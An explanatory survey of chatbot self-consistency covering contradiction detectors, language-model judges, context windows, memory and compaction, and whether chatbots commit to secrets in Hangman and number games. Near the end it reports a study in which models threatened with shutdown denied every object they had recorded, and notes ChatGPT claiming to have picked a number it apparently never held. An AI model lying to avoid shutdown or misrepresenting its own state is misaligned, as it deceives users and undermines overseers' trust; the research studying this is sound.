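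A detector trained on human-written contradictions correctly classified 95.2% of human-written test cases but only 54.0% to 65.5% of machine-written ones, depending on which model wrote them. Guessing would have scored 50%. Training on other models' contradictions raised accuracy on the machine-written cases to between 69.0% and 80.0%.

The way the test replies were selected puts the older detector at a disadvantage in this comparison. To find contradictions efficiently, Sato and colleagues had each model write 100 candidate replies and kept the one that Nie and colleagues' detector rated most likely to be a contradiction. The consistent replies in the test are therefore ones that a very similar detector had already ranked as most likely to be contradictions. On Nie and colleagues' chatbot conversations, which were not selected this way, the new detector scored 78.7% and the old one 74.9%.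 Training the old one on all of DECODE instead of about half raised its score to 82.9%, so machine-written examples help but do not fully replace human-written ones.

### Language models as judges

Developers now often use large language models to grade conversations. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models do this. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same document, with a single flaw in one turn of one conversation. Each model got credit only if it correctly identified the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and which of seven kinds of flaw it was.

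Self-contradiction is one of the seven. The instructions for it call for something subtler than a speaker who claims to be a lawyer and later a doctor. For example, an assistant might call something the primary factor and later "one of several factors" without acknowledging the change. An assistant that says what has changed and why does not count as flawed.

Tang and colleagues rate judges and conversation pairs on a single Elo scale, as in chess. A judge wins against a pair by answering correctly, and a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959 and gpt-oss-20b last with 762. Tang and colleagues give no separate score for self-contradiction, but the pairs' ratings allow a rough estimate. The two hardest kinds of flaw have median ratings of 1525 and 1475, and the two easiest both have 849, so the median for self-contradiction should lie between 849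 and 1475. On a typical case, Gemini 3.1 Pro would then be right at least 94% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b between 2% and 38%.

Of the 96 pairs with a self-contradiction that passed the automatic checks, some judges were right and others wrong on 94. Some of the weaker judges' errors were in naming the flaw, because they tended to call other flaws "evasion". They may have detected a flaw without recognising it as a contradiction.

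Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to everyday monitoring. GPT-5.5 ranked second as a judge of conversations it had written but seventh on those written by Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus ranked third on its own conversations and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. A model thus seems to find flaws more easily in its own writing. The judges also knew that one conversation in each pair was worse, whereas a monitor has to decide whether a single conversation contains any flaw. In a smaller test closer to monitoring, judges rated conversations one at a time from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the sound conversations over four points higher on average than the flawed ones, but the difference was less than one point for the three weakest judges. The base-rate problem would still affect even a good judge searching thousands of mostly consistent replies.

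### What comparing pairs misses

A pairwise detector, however accurate, will miss contradictions that arise only from three replies together, such as the chatbot's claims about its own age and its sister's. Zheng and colleagues report that contradictions involving several turns were rare in the conversations they read. This limitation may therefore matter less for small talk than for an assistant that keeps a budget or a travel plan, which makes many statements that have to be consistent with one another.

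Detectors can miss a contradiction that requires arithmetic, even when two replies are enough to reveal it. In an example from *CDConv*, a chatbot agrees that it works two or three hours a day and later gives its hours as 8.30 in the morning to 6.30 in the evening. The second reply implies a ten-hour day, but the detectors that Zheng and colleagues examined missed the contradiction.

Comparing pairs of messages can also penalise correct replies. If an assistant corrects a museum's opening time after the user pastes in a notice, a detector that compares only the assistant's own messages will flag the correction because its input doesn't include the notice. A system that uses this detector for re-ranking may then prefer a reply that repeats the wrong time. To distinguish such a correction from an answer that changes merely because the user challenged it, the system must also process the user's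 messages and assess whether they contain a reason to change.

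## What a chatbot can see of its own earlier answers, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 the leading chatbots lost access to their own answers within a few turns. Many assistants now accept up to a million tokens, so an answer that a user remembers is usually still in the model's input. There are exceptions, some of which are hard for a user to notice.

### Contexts of 128 tokens

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a generation-based chatbot from Google with 2.6 billion parameters. Meena could read up to 128 tokens of conversation, covering at most seven turns. BlenderBot had the same 128-token limit, and Roller and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore could not refer back to anything it had said before those 128 tokens.

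They also measured average message lengths, which make it possible to work out how soon an answer disappeared. BlenderBot's messages averaged 21.3 tokens and its human partners' 16.3. Suppose it has just told the user where it lives. When the n-th user message after that arrives, the conversation since the answer consists of n user messages and n − 1 further replies:

16.3n + 21.3(n − 1)

For n = 3 this comes to 91.5 tokens, which leaves enough room for the answer. For n = 4 it comes to 129.1, so the answer has dropped out completely. On average, an answer stayed in BlenderBot's input for the next three replies but not the fourth.

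Meena lost its answers at the same point, but because its context was limited to seven turns. By the fourth user message after an answer, the four user messages and the three replies between them filled all seven. Its messages and its partners' were only about half as long, so 128 tokens would have held more of them.

BlenderBot's popular 20-token minimum for replies also reduced the number of earlier replies it could see. Without the minimum, its messages averaged 9.5 tokens and its partners' averaged 11.3. By the same calculation, an answer would have stayed in view for six replies instead of three.

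The tests of the time were poorly suited to measuring this effect. Adiwardana and colleagues' fixed test conversations had at most three turns before the reply. In one, a speaker says they mostly like science fiction films, and the other asks for a favourite. The reply "I don't like movies" would contradict the earlier answer, but that answer is still in the context. Their live conversations lasted at least 14 turns, long enough for early answers to drop out of the context. However, judges marked whether each reply made sense, so the results did not separate contradictions from other replies that made no sense.

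Roller and colleagues also warn against blaming every apparent lapse of memory on the limit. For example, a user might mention having a dog, and BlenderBot might later ask what pets the user has. If the mention of the dog is still in the context, the model has failed to draw the obvious conclusion from it.

### Longer contexts and written memories

Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021), in *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, collected conversations far too long to fit in 128 tokens. Pairs of crowd workers played characters from Persona-Chat who had talked before and were catching up after an imaginary break of hours or days. A different worker might play the same character in the next session, so the workers received written summaries of the earlier sessions. The test conversations had five sessions and about 66 messages each.

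Xu and colleagues extended the window of the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot to 1,024 tokens and added two kinds of memory. One stores the earlier sessions and retrieves the most relevant ones for the generator to read. The other stores summaries. After each message, a separate model writes a sentence about anything new worth keeping, or writes nothing. People who did the same task by hand wrote nothing for 42% of messages.

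The earlier sessions mattered most in the opening messages, when the speakers greeted each other again. For those messages in the second session, perplexity was 9.96 without the first session, 7.55 with its full text and 6.98 with summaries written by people. Over the whole second session, the corresponding figures were 9.46, 9.18 and 9.04.

The contribution of a speaker's own earlier statements is less clear. The model's perplexity on those openings was 7.66 when it received only the summary of the partner's statements and 8.40 when it received only the summary of the speaker's own. Xu and colleagues write that the speaker's own summary was slightly more important, but by these figures the partner's was. The model did best with both summaries, so the speaker's own statements were of some use.

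In another test, crowd workers chatted with each model as if it were their fifth session. The original BlenderBot referred to the other speaker's topics in 14.5% of its replies, compared with 33.8% for one version with summary memory. These two models referred to the chatbot's own topics about equally often, in 19.9% and 19.6% of replies. Two other versions with summary memory did so slightly more often, at 22.1% and 24.2%. The memory thus mainly helped the chatbot bring up what the user had said. Xu and colleagues did not count contradictions.

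Facebook AI Research announced a chatbot with a memory of this kind in *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021). According to human evaluators, it used earlier sessions 55% more than the first BlenderBot did. Facebook also conceded that such models "will sometimes contradict themselves".

Atkins, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's*, examined how the released system stores and uses its memories. For each message from the user or the system, a summariser writes either a short memory or a flag that there is nothing to keep. Before each reply, the system ranks its memories and adds the top five to the context. It therefore keeps a plain-text record of some of its own claims, which can last for weeks after those claims have left the 128-token window.

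The record has gaps, though. The summariser reads each message without the conversation around it. If a user asks whether the chatbot has children and it replies "Yes, two", the summariser receives only "Yes, two" and cannot record what there are two of. The summariser is also much more likely to store personal remarks than factual ones, so the chatbot would probably remember its favourite ice cream flavour better than a pharmacy's closing time it had given. When Atkins and colleagues gave the summariser 7,178 statements from a collection of rumours about COVID-19, it made a memory from only 5.27% of them. When they put "My favorite icecream flavor is" in front of each statement, the share rose to 93.22%.

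*BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a successor that divides the work into more steps. One step decides whether the reply needs long-term memory, and if it does, another step chooses a memory. If either step goes wrong, the system may contradict the right answer even when it has stored it.

### Mistaking the user's lines for its own

A model can also fail to treat an earlier answer as its own even when the whole answer is in its input. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, trained BlenderBot to play characters in a fantasy game. In one scene it plays a castle kitchen helper talking to a hunter who is selling meat. When the hunter names a price, the model replies that it has no money because it is "just a poor hunter".

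Human annotators found that the model mistook its identity in 6.45% of its replies, and at least one such mistake appeared in 35.1% of conversations. People playing the same game mistook their identity in 1.34% of messages.

A longer window did not solve the problem. The description of the character could drop out of a short window as the conversation went on, so Shuster and colleagues trained a version with a window of 1,024 tokens, enough to hold the entire context in every example. It mistook its identity in 7.35% of replies and 38.4% of conversations, a small increase over the short-window version that could be due to chance.

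The context contained the information needed to avoid most of these mistakes. Given the same scene and conversation, a ranking model trained to recognise speakers correctly identified which of the two characters had said a line in 89.8% of cases. Shuster and colleagues tried several ways of making the generator use this information, such as having it attend to its character's description a second time. Their best models made nearly 65% fewer identity mistakes.

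### How a present assistant continues a conversation

Present assistants receive each message with a label that shows whose it is. In a request to a Claude model, the labels are "user" and "assistant". If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the user's messages and a₁ and a₂ the replies, the model's inputs for three successive turns are:

- **First turn:** u₁
- **Second turn:** u₁, a₁, u₂
- **Third turn:** u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃

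The input also includes the developer's instructions, which the user normally does not see. The model processes its first answer as part of the input, much as it processes the user's messages. Anthropic's *Messages examples* notes that earlier "assistant" messages need not come from Claude, because developers can write them. If a developer inserts a reply in which the assistant says it is a lawyer, a model that stays consistent with the transcript will keep claiming to be one. The "assistant" label shows which statements the assistant should treat as its own, whether or not the model produced them.

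Since November 2026, developers have also been able to store the conversation on Anthropic's server and send only the new messages. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describes this as a way to make requests smaller and replies start sooner. A stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request, so an application still needs its own copy to continue the conversation the next day.

According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, most current Claude models can handle a million tokens, and older ones 200,000. At the message lengths measured for BlenderBot, a million tokens would hold about 26,600 exchanges. Today's assistants write much longer replies, and documents, images and search results also take up space. But even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, a million tokens would hold 1,000 exchanges.

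A model may not use everything in a large context window well. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as "context rot".

### Where an earlier answer can survive

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) lists the parts of an assistant that might store a secret between turns. The table adapts that list to ordinary answers and adds the summaries that systems write when a conversation gets long.

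| Place | What it keeps of an earlier answer | For how long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nothing | They stay the same until the developer releases a new model | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Transcript | The exact wording | The whole conversation, unless the application cuts or summarises it | The user and the model |
| Key-value cache | Nothing beyond what the tokens already determine | Usually one request, sometimes longer | The software that runs the model |
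| Reasoning tokens | Steps and assumptions behind the answer | One turn or the whole conversation, depending on the product | The model, and in some products the developer or user |
| Summary | A shortened version | Until another summary replaces it | The model and the developer |
| Memory across chats | Selected facts, mostly about the user | From one chat to the next | The user, and the model when the system supplies them |

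The weights are the model's parameters. All users share them, and they stay fixed during a conversation, as they did in the older models.

The key-value cache is easier to mistake for a memory of the conversation. A transformer computes two vectors for every token at each attention layer. The key helps determine how much weight later tokens give to this one, and the value is what goes into the weighted average. The system stores both so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token it writes. Each pair depends only on the fixed weights and the tokens so far:

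(kᵢ, vᵢ) = g(x₁, x₂, …, xᵢ)

If a user returns to a conversation the next morning, after the provider has deleted the cache, the system processes the transcript again and gets the same keys and values, apart from possible rounding differences. Recomputing them takes time and computing power, but deleting the cache loses no information. As Kocakir and Ugurdag point out, chance affects the computation only through the tokens the system picks. If the model nearly recommended a different restaurant but never wrote its name, the cache holds no record of that beyond what the system could recompute from the text.

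Providers sometimes keep a cache for longer so they can reuse it when a new request begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic notes that this changes what developers pay for the repeated tokens, but the tokens still take up space in the context window.

Reasoning tokens can preserve information that is missing from the visible answer. Suppose a user asks how long a drive will take. In its reasoning, the model allows 45 minutes for lunch, but it answers only "about five hours". The user then asks whether that includes a break. If the reasoning is still in the context, the model can find the lunch stop there. If not, it has to guess, and it may say that five hours is the driving time alone, an error that nobody could detect from the visible transcript.

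Products differ in how long they keep the reasoning. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes discarding it between turns as normal practice in chat interfaces. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, OpenAI's guidance to developers describes conversations that work this way, but developers can also choose to carry the reasoning forward. Anthropic's service removes earlier reasoning for older Claude models but keeps it by default for newer ones, including every Opus model since 4.5 and every Sonnet model since 4.6. Keeping the reasoning matters most when an assistant has to keep something secret, as in a guessing game, but the driving example shows that it can also affect ordinary answers.

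Voice assistants have no additional place to store earlier answers. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that OpenAI's voice services also build a session from messages, audio and transcripts, and that the application must supply anything that was not spoken.

### What gets lost when a chat grows long

If a request is longer than the context window, Anthropic's service rejects it, so the application must first remove or shorten something. Chat applications such as claude.ai can drop the oldest turns. Meena also lost its older answers, but much earlier in a conversation.

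The alternative is to summarise the old turns, which Anthropic calls compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction* explains that the model writes a summary once the input passes a set length, and that on later requests the service drops everything before the summary. AWS's *Compaction*, which documents the use of Claude through Amazon's cloud service, gives the default threshold as 150,000 tokens. A model with a million-token window can therefore lose the original wording of an answer while 85% of the window is still empty. One reason to summarise so early, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, is that replies get worse as a conversation grows.

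Applications can limit the damage by keeping the last few turns word for word. Developers can also write their own instructions for the summary, which Anthropic recommends when the default summary omits something needed in a later turn, though nobody knows in advance what that will be.

Suppose a user is planning a trip to an island in September and asks when the last boat back leaves on Sundays. The assistant says it leaves at 18:30 until the end of September and at 16:00 from October. The conversation then turns to hotels, walks and restaurants, and at some point the system summarises it. Later, the user moves the trip to October and asks again when the last boat leaves.

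| What the context now contains about the boat | Likely reply | Consistent with the first answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 16:00 | Yes |
| Nothing, because the application has dropped the oldest turns | A new search, a question to the user or a guess | Only if the search or guess produces the same time |
| A summary with "last Sunday boat 18:30" | 18:30 | No |
| A summary with "last Sunday boat 18:30, from October 16:00" | 16:00 | Yes |

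The summary in the third row was reasonable when the system wrote it. The user was going in September, so the October time seemed safe to leave out. It became important only when the plans changed, and by then it was no longer in the context.

Losing the whole answer may do less harm than losing only its qualification. A model with no boat time in its context has some reason to look it up. If the context contains only "last Sunday boat 18:30", the model has a definite answer and no sign that a qualification is missing. If it repeats that time, the user could arrive at the harbour up to two and a half hours late.

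A detector that compared only the assistant's own messages might miss the mistake too, because it was the user who mentioned October.

Standard instructions for summaries may not do much to protect such details. The UK government's AI Security Institute publishes testing software called Inspect that can summarise long conversations. The default instructions call for an overview of the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. The October boat could count as context to preserve, but the instructions do not require the model to copy the conditions attached to its earlier answers.

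The risk grows if the system repeatedly summarises a conversation, because each new summary is based on the last. If a qualification has a 90% chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving five rounds is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Most questions probably don't depend on such details. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that one-sentence summaries of a model's earlier replies often worked as well as the full text while using about an eighth of the context. But their judge rated only how well each new reply answered the user and stayed on topic, and did not separately score whether it agreed with earlier answers.

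Users may not be able to tell that any of this has happened. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a related feature that clears material, such as old search results, before the input reaches the model, while the application keeps the full history. A user can therefore scroll up to text that the model no longer receives. An application that summarises can create the same mismatch. When the assistant then gets the boat wrong, it seems to have ignored a line that is still on the screen.

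### Memory from one chat to the next

A new chat normally begins without the transcripts of earlier ones. Some products store selected information as text and add it to the context of later chats. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe ChatGPT's memory as a store of "saved memories" and insights from past chats, designed to hold facts about the user and open to the user's inspection. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, saves its own notes, such as commands that worked and mistakes to avoid. According to Anthropic, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes into each new session, whichever is less.

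More elaborate systems also edit what they have stored. In Mem0, as Baldelli and colleagues describe it, a language model extracts facts from a conversation and then adds, updates or deletes entries. If a user who lived in Leeds says that they have moved to York, the system can replace the old entry. A system that simply kept every statement might still retrieve Leeds.

Saving facts about the user does little to keep the assistant's own answers consistent. Suppose that on Monday an assistant recommends the northern route for a walk and saves only that the user likes hiking. In a new chat on Tuesday, it may tell the same person that the southern route is clearly better. BlenderBot 2's memory was more thorough than one limited to facts about the user, because it also made memories from its own messages.

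Even when a system has stored an earlier answer, it has to retrieve that answer, and the model has to generate a reply consistent with it. Suppose the system retrieves the right answer 90% of the time, and the model's reply is consistent with it in 95% of those cases. Retrieval will then produce a consistent reply in 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, of cases. In the remaining cases, the new reply may still agree with the old one by chance, or because the question has only one sensible answer.

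A test that checks only whether a system can find an old fact doesn't show how consistent its answers are. According to Baldelli and colleagues, work on long-term memory, including LoCoMo and Mem0, has concentrated on recalling, organising and staying consistent with what someone has said openly. They instead tested Mem0 and three similar systems on a choice that the assistant had made but not revealed, and found that retrieval did not preserve it.

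### Whether chatbots still forget their answers

The 2015 film-subtitle model did not receive its previous answer, even when the next question followed immediately. If a current assistant said it was a lawyer and then, one question later, a doctor, forgetting would be a poor explanation, because the first answer would be only a few dozen tokens back in a context window that may hold a million.

These models still do not remember in a narrower sense, because the system has to supply their earlier answers for every reply. This matters little as long as the full transcript is there, since the model then has the exact wording of everything it has said, while most people cannot recall their own conversations that precisely.

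Forgetting is still a plausible cause when the contradiction comes after a very long conversation or in a different chat, or when it concerns an assumption made only in the reasoning. A user who suspects forgetting can ask the assistant to quote its earlier answer. If the assistant reproduces a distinctive sentence word for word, it almost certainly has the text in its context, and the contradiction has another cause. A wrong quotation is harder to interpret, because a model can misquote text that is in its context.

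## Secrets a chatbot says it has chosen, 2023 to 2026

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game in which a chatbot is supposed to think of the object. If the user gives up and asks what it was, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits.

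Someone who had thought of a piano at the start would say "piano" both times. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never chose an object. Each answer it gives fits the earlier ones and narrows the range of objects it could name at the end. Neither version of the conversation contradicts itself, so a user who never regenerates the reply has no reason to suspect that the chatbot hadn't chosen an object.

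*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a stricter version of this test. The user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". The temperature is 0 until the user asks for the number, so the transcript and the model's state are the same in every run up to that point. If one run then gives 7 and another gives 3, the difference must come from random sampling in the final reply.

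When a chatbot names its secret late in a conversation, the answer is poor evidence that it chose that secret earlier. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* reports that the target a model has supposedly selected in a riddle game changes from turn to turn. Shkolnikov objects that asking for the target adds new text to the model's input. The changing answers may show only what the model favours after each question, and there may have been no earlier belief to change.

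### A secret that the transcript does not contain

Baldelli and colleagues prove that this difficulty is built into ordinary chat. They consider tasks in which an assistant must choose a secret s from a set D before the first question. Every correct reply then follows from a fixed rule, given the secret, the transcript and the user's latest message. In Hangman, for example, the secret is a word, and the rule determines where a guessed letter appears in it. The proof uses three definitions:

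- **Public-only agent:** apart from chance, each reply depends only on the visible transcript Hₜ₋₁ and the latest message xₜ. In symbols, yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where π gives the probability of each possible reply.
- **Hidden-state consistency:** all the replies are correct for one fixed secret.
- **Public underdetermination:** until the rules of the game settle the secret, the transcript fits at least one other secret too.

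By the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both hidden-state consistency and public underdetermination. To see why, suppose the secret is either "pear" or "plum". The chatbot has printed four blanks, and the user has guessed P. Both words begin with P and contain no other P, so the transcript still fits both. The user now guesses E.

1. If the secret is "pear", the correct reply puts an E in the second blank. If it is "plum", the correct reply is that there is no E.
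2. A consistent chatbot must give the correct reply with probability 1, whichever word it chose.
3. The chatbot has not written either word down, so its input is the same in both cases. It therefore gives each possible reply the same probability in both cases.
4. The two replies cannot both have probability 1, so the chatbot must fail for at least one of the words.

Choosing the answer at random does not help. If the chatbot says the word contains an E 60% of the time, it is wrong in 40% of the games where the secret is "pear" and 60% of those where it is "plum". It could avoid this by writing something in the transcript that identifies the word, but the user could read that too.

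The proof applies only if the chatbot could have chosen either word. A chatbot that always chooses "pear" needs no record of its choice, because it can arrive at "pear" again on every turn. Its replies would all fit that word, and a user who did not know its habit could not rule out "plum", so it would meet both definitions as written. The theorem does not cover this case, because the proof rules out a public-only agent that stays consistent with whichever word it happened to choose.

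### Whether models return to the same secret

Models choose some secrets more often than others. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret word in Hangman, the larger of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models gave "planet" more than any other word, and the smaller one often gave "python". Two Qwen3 models tended to give "elephant" and "apple". *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) finds that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a language model to follow requests, creates and strengthens similar preferences for certain numbers.

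The experiment in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to check whether a model can use a favourite number in place of a remembered one. The researchers gave 17 models a short conversation in which the assistant had already said it was thinking of a number from 1 to 10. They then asked whether the number was 1, 2, and so on, with 200 separate trials for each number. If a model had a number in mind and answered honestly, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers should add up to 1. A model that returned to 7 every time would say "yes" in all 200 trials for 7 and "no" to every other number.

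For 11 of the 17 models, the rates added up to less than 0.05. These models almost always answered "no" when asked whether they had chosen a particular number, even when it was 7, which was clearly the most common choice among the models that did say "yes".

Three models had totals between 0.98 and 1.2, but a total near 1 does not prove that a model had chosen a number. A model that answered "yes" 10% of the time for each of the ten numbers would also reach 1. One of the three, a version of GPT-4o, had a total of 1.085 for numbers up to 10, but 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. If it had reliably returned to one number in each range, each total would have been 1.

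### Asking the same question in copies of a conversation

Baldelli and colleagues tested their theorem by making copies of a conversation and continuing each one differently. A simple program played Hangman against a model for four turns. In one copy, the model was then asked to reveal its secret word. In each of the others, it was asked whether the secret word was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all of them fitted the transcript. The model passed if it said "yes" to the revealed word and "no" to the other four. It failed if it had already given the word away during the game.

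They also tried a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with a hidden condition and the program asks about symptoms. Each percentage below comes from 50 conversations per model, and ranges cover several models or products.

| What the model received besides the transcript | Hangman, all four models | Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B |
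|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Text from one of four memory products | 0–14% | 0–4% | 2–50% | 8–20% | 6–28% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |
| Private notes, best design | 76–100% | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |

The memory products failed at Hangman because they stored what was already in the conversation. In one game, Mem0 recorded that the user wanted to guess "h" and that the secret word should be in lowercase. In another game, the private notes contained the secret word ("planet"), its length and the letters guessed so far.

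In the best design, a separate step rewrites the notes after every reply. This step receives the model's reasoning for that turn, so it can copy the secret before the system discards the reasoning. The notes were usually under 100 tokens long, about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning. When the model had to decide whether to update its notes, its Hangman score fell to between 12% and 78%, even though the method of rewriting them was the same.

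The diagnosis task was harder, partly because models revealed the condition they had chosen. Qwen3 32B did this often, and it counted as a failure even if everything the model said about the condition was consistent. Its low scores with private notes are therefore weak evidence that the notes failed to preserve its choice.

GPT-OSS 120B had the strongest favourite word of the four models, "planet", but passed only 12% of its Hangman tests without private information. It usually failed by saying "yes" to several candidates, which it would not have done if it had arrived at "planet" each time. In the diagnosis task, where it favoured sarcoidosis, it passed 26% of the time without private information and 50% with Mem0. Saying "yes" to one of the five candidates at random would have matched the revealed condition only 20% of the time. Some of these passes probably came from arriving at the same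 condition again, although Baldelli and colleagues did not test this directly. Returning to a favourite seems to be a real loophole in their theorem, but the models did so unreliably.

Each score in the table comes from 50 conversations, so small differences mean little. When Baldelli and colleagues copied the Hangman conversations after two, four, six or eight turns, GPT-OSS 120B passed 8% to 18% of the tests when it had no private information. When it had its earlier reasoning, it passed at least 94% in these repeat runs, compared with 82% in the main experiment.

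In November 2025 they also played Hangman with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through the ordinary chat interfaces. Gemini showed summaries of its reasoning, and in the first one it chose "GALAXY". It printed six blanks, and the user asked whether the word contained an A. By then the word in its reasoning was "JUNGLE", so it replied that there was no A. The user could not have detected the switch from the visible replies, because many six-letter words have no A. Giving Gemini access to its earlier reasoning could have prevented the switch.

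*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) also used copied conversations, but kept the secret in the input. Three models played Twenty Questions and wrote the selected object in a separate field of every reply. The researchers then asked about each remaining object in its own copy of the conversation. Under the plain rules, no model ever denied all the objects. When the instructions threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied all of them in 26.72% of games and Qwen3 235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did.

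Marioriyad and colleagues call this deception, and the term is partly justified because the models denied an object they had written down. But the instructions gave the models a motive to lie, so the result does not show that they would lie about a secret without such pressure. The term would be misleading for a model in the Hangman experiment that said "no" to every candidate, because that model had no record to contradict.

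### Five games of Bulls-and-Cows

The game Bulls-and-Cows can show the exact turn at which a chatbot contradicts itself. The host chooses a five-digit number with no repeated digit for the other player to guess. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 because four digits are in the right place, and 45987 scores −2 because two are in the number but in the wrong place.

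The first digit cannot be 0, so there are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible secrets. Kocakir and Ugurdag wrote a program that checks all of them after every answer and keeps those that fit the answers so far. If no number is left, the host's answers contradict each other.

In their simulations with an honest host and a player who always guesses one of the remaining numbers, the median number of possible secrets left is 3,864 after one answer and 5 after four. At that point, most possible answers to the next guess would contradict earlier ones. A host that gives each guess a plausible score but ignores its earlier answers contradicts itself in 12% of games by turn 2, 79% by turn 5 and 100% by turn 7.

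A host that considers the earlier answers on 95% of turns still contradicts itself in 12% of games. The chance of at least one lapse in six turns is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, but some lapses cause no contradiction because the new answer can happen to fit the earlier ones. The share of games with a contradiction rises to 24% if the host considers the earlier answers on 90% of turns, and to 41% if it does so on 80%.

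On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice. A web page chose each guess at random from the numbers that still fitted ChatGPT's answers and read it aloud. ChatGPT said at the start of every game that it had picked a number, and it contradicted itself in all five.

| Game | First contradiction | Numbers that still fitted just before it | Number named at the end | Answers that number contradicted |
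|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn 4 | 3 | 12450 | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | Turn 5 | 2 | 46780 | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | Turn 5 | 30 | 63751 | 4 of 5 |
| 4 | Turn 7 | 1 | 34785 | 5 of 7 |
| 5 | Turn 6 | 2 | None; it said it had forgotten | |

In game 4, ChatGPT's first answer left 6,864 possible numbers. The next four reduced them to 810, 167, 20 and 2, and the sixth left only 73685. The page then guessed 73685. The only answer consistent with the previous six was +5, a win for the player, but ChatGPT answered +2, which left no number that fitted all its answers.

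When the player gave up, ChatGPT said its number was 34785, which contradicted five of its seven answers, including the last. The last guess, 73685, has the 8 and the 5 in the right places and the 7 and the 3 in the wrong ones, so it should have scored +2 −2.

Every guess in all five games was consistent with ChatGPT's previous answers, so ChatGPT could always have replied "+5", but it never did. Most of the models in Huang and colleagues' number test also tended not to confirm a guess.

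These contradictions do not prove that ChatGPT had no number, because a model could have access to its number and still compare the digits badly. Game 5 suggests poor scoring, since ChatGPT gave the answer +1 −3 five times in a row. Repeating the games with the number written in the model's instructions would help distinguish poor scoring from the lack of a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag estimate that ChatGPT's results best match a simulated host that keeps to its earlier answers on about 30% of turns, but with only five games, rates up to about 60% also fit reasonably well.

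### Consistent answers without a choice

The host of a number-guessing game can, in principle, avoid contradictions without keeping a secret number. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe a host that, before each reply, finds all the numbers still possible, picks one at random, scores the guess against it and then forgets the number. Each answer is correct for at least one remaining number, so at least one possible secret always remains.

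The player cannot tell such a host from an honest one by its answers. Suppose again that only "pear" and "plum" are possible. An honest host that picks one by coin toss before the game will confirm an E in half of all games. A host that tosses the coin only when the player guesses E will also confirm it in half of all games, and when it does, its later answers will fit "pear". In the simulation, players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against either kind of host.

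A system's answers are consistent if at least one secret fits them all. The system is committed if it chose one secret before the first question and bases its answers on that secret. A committed system that makes no mistakes always gives consistent answers, but a system can also do so without being committed.

The experiment with copied Hangman conversations tests whether the host has committed to a word, and a host can score poorly without contradicting itself in a single conversation. Suppose five words are equally likely and the host picks again in each copy. It confirms the word it revealed with probability 0.2 and rejects each of the others with probability 0.8, so it passes with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%. That is within the 2–12% range that models without private information achieved. Their low scores show that they had not kept to a secret word, but do not measure how often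 a player would notice a contradiction.

Real models do worse than this ideal host because it is difficult to fit each new answer to all the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues told models to imagine an object and then asked up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games and GPT-4o mini in all 200. Contradictions were most common after 30 to 40 questions for GPT-4o and after 20 to 30 for GPT-4o mini. A newer model might answer more questions before contradicting itself, but if it had no object to refer to, it would still have to check each answer against a growing list of earlier ones.

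A model that hasn't chosen a secret can still give consistent answers by reasoning, provided any secret would work. In another of their experiments, a model is told to think of four numbers and then follow instructions to copy, move and remove them. Whatever the numbers are, the steps guarantee that the last one left equals one set aside earlier. In the revised version, models that answered immediately named matching numbers at most 26% of the time, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, succeeded in all 150 trials. It could have invented the four numbers when the final question arrived and worked through the steps then. In Hangman, a word invented at the end also has to fit every answer the model has already given.

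In a casual game, it may not matter much whether the host ever chose a secret, as long as its answers are perfectly consistent. The player gets the same kind of puzzle and wins just as often. The main objection to a host that never chose is that it falsely claims to have picked a number.

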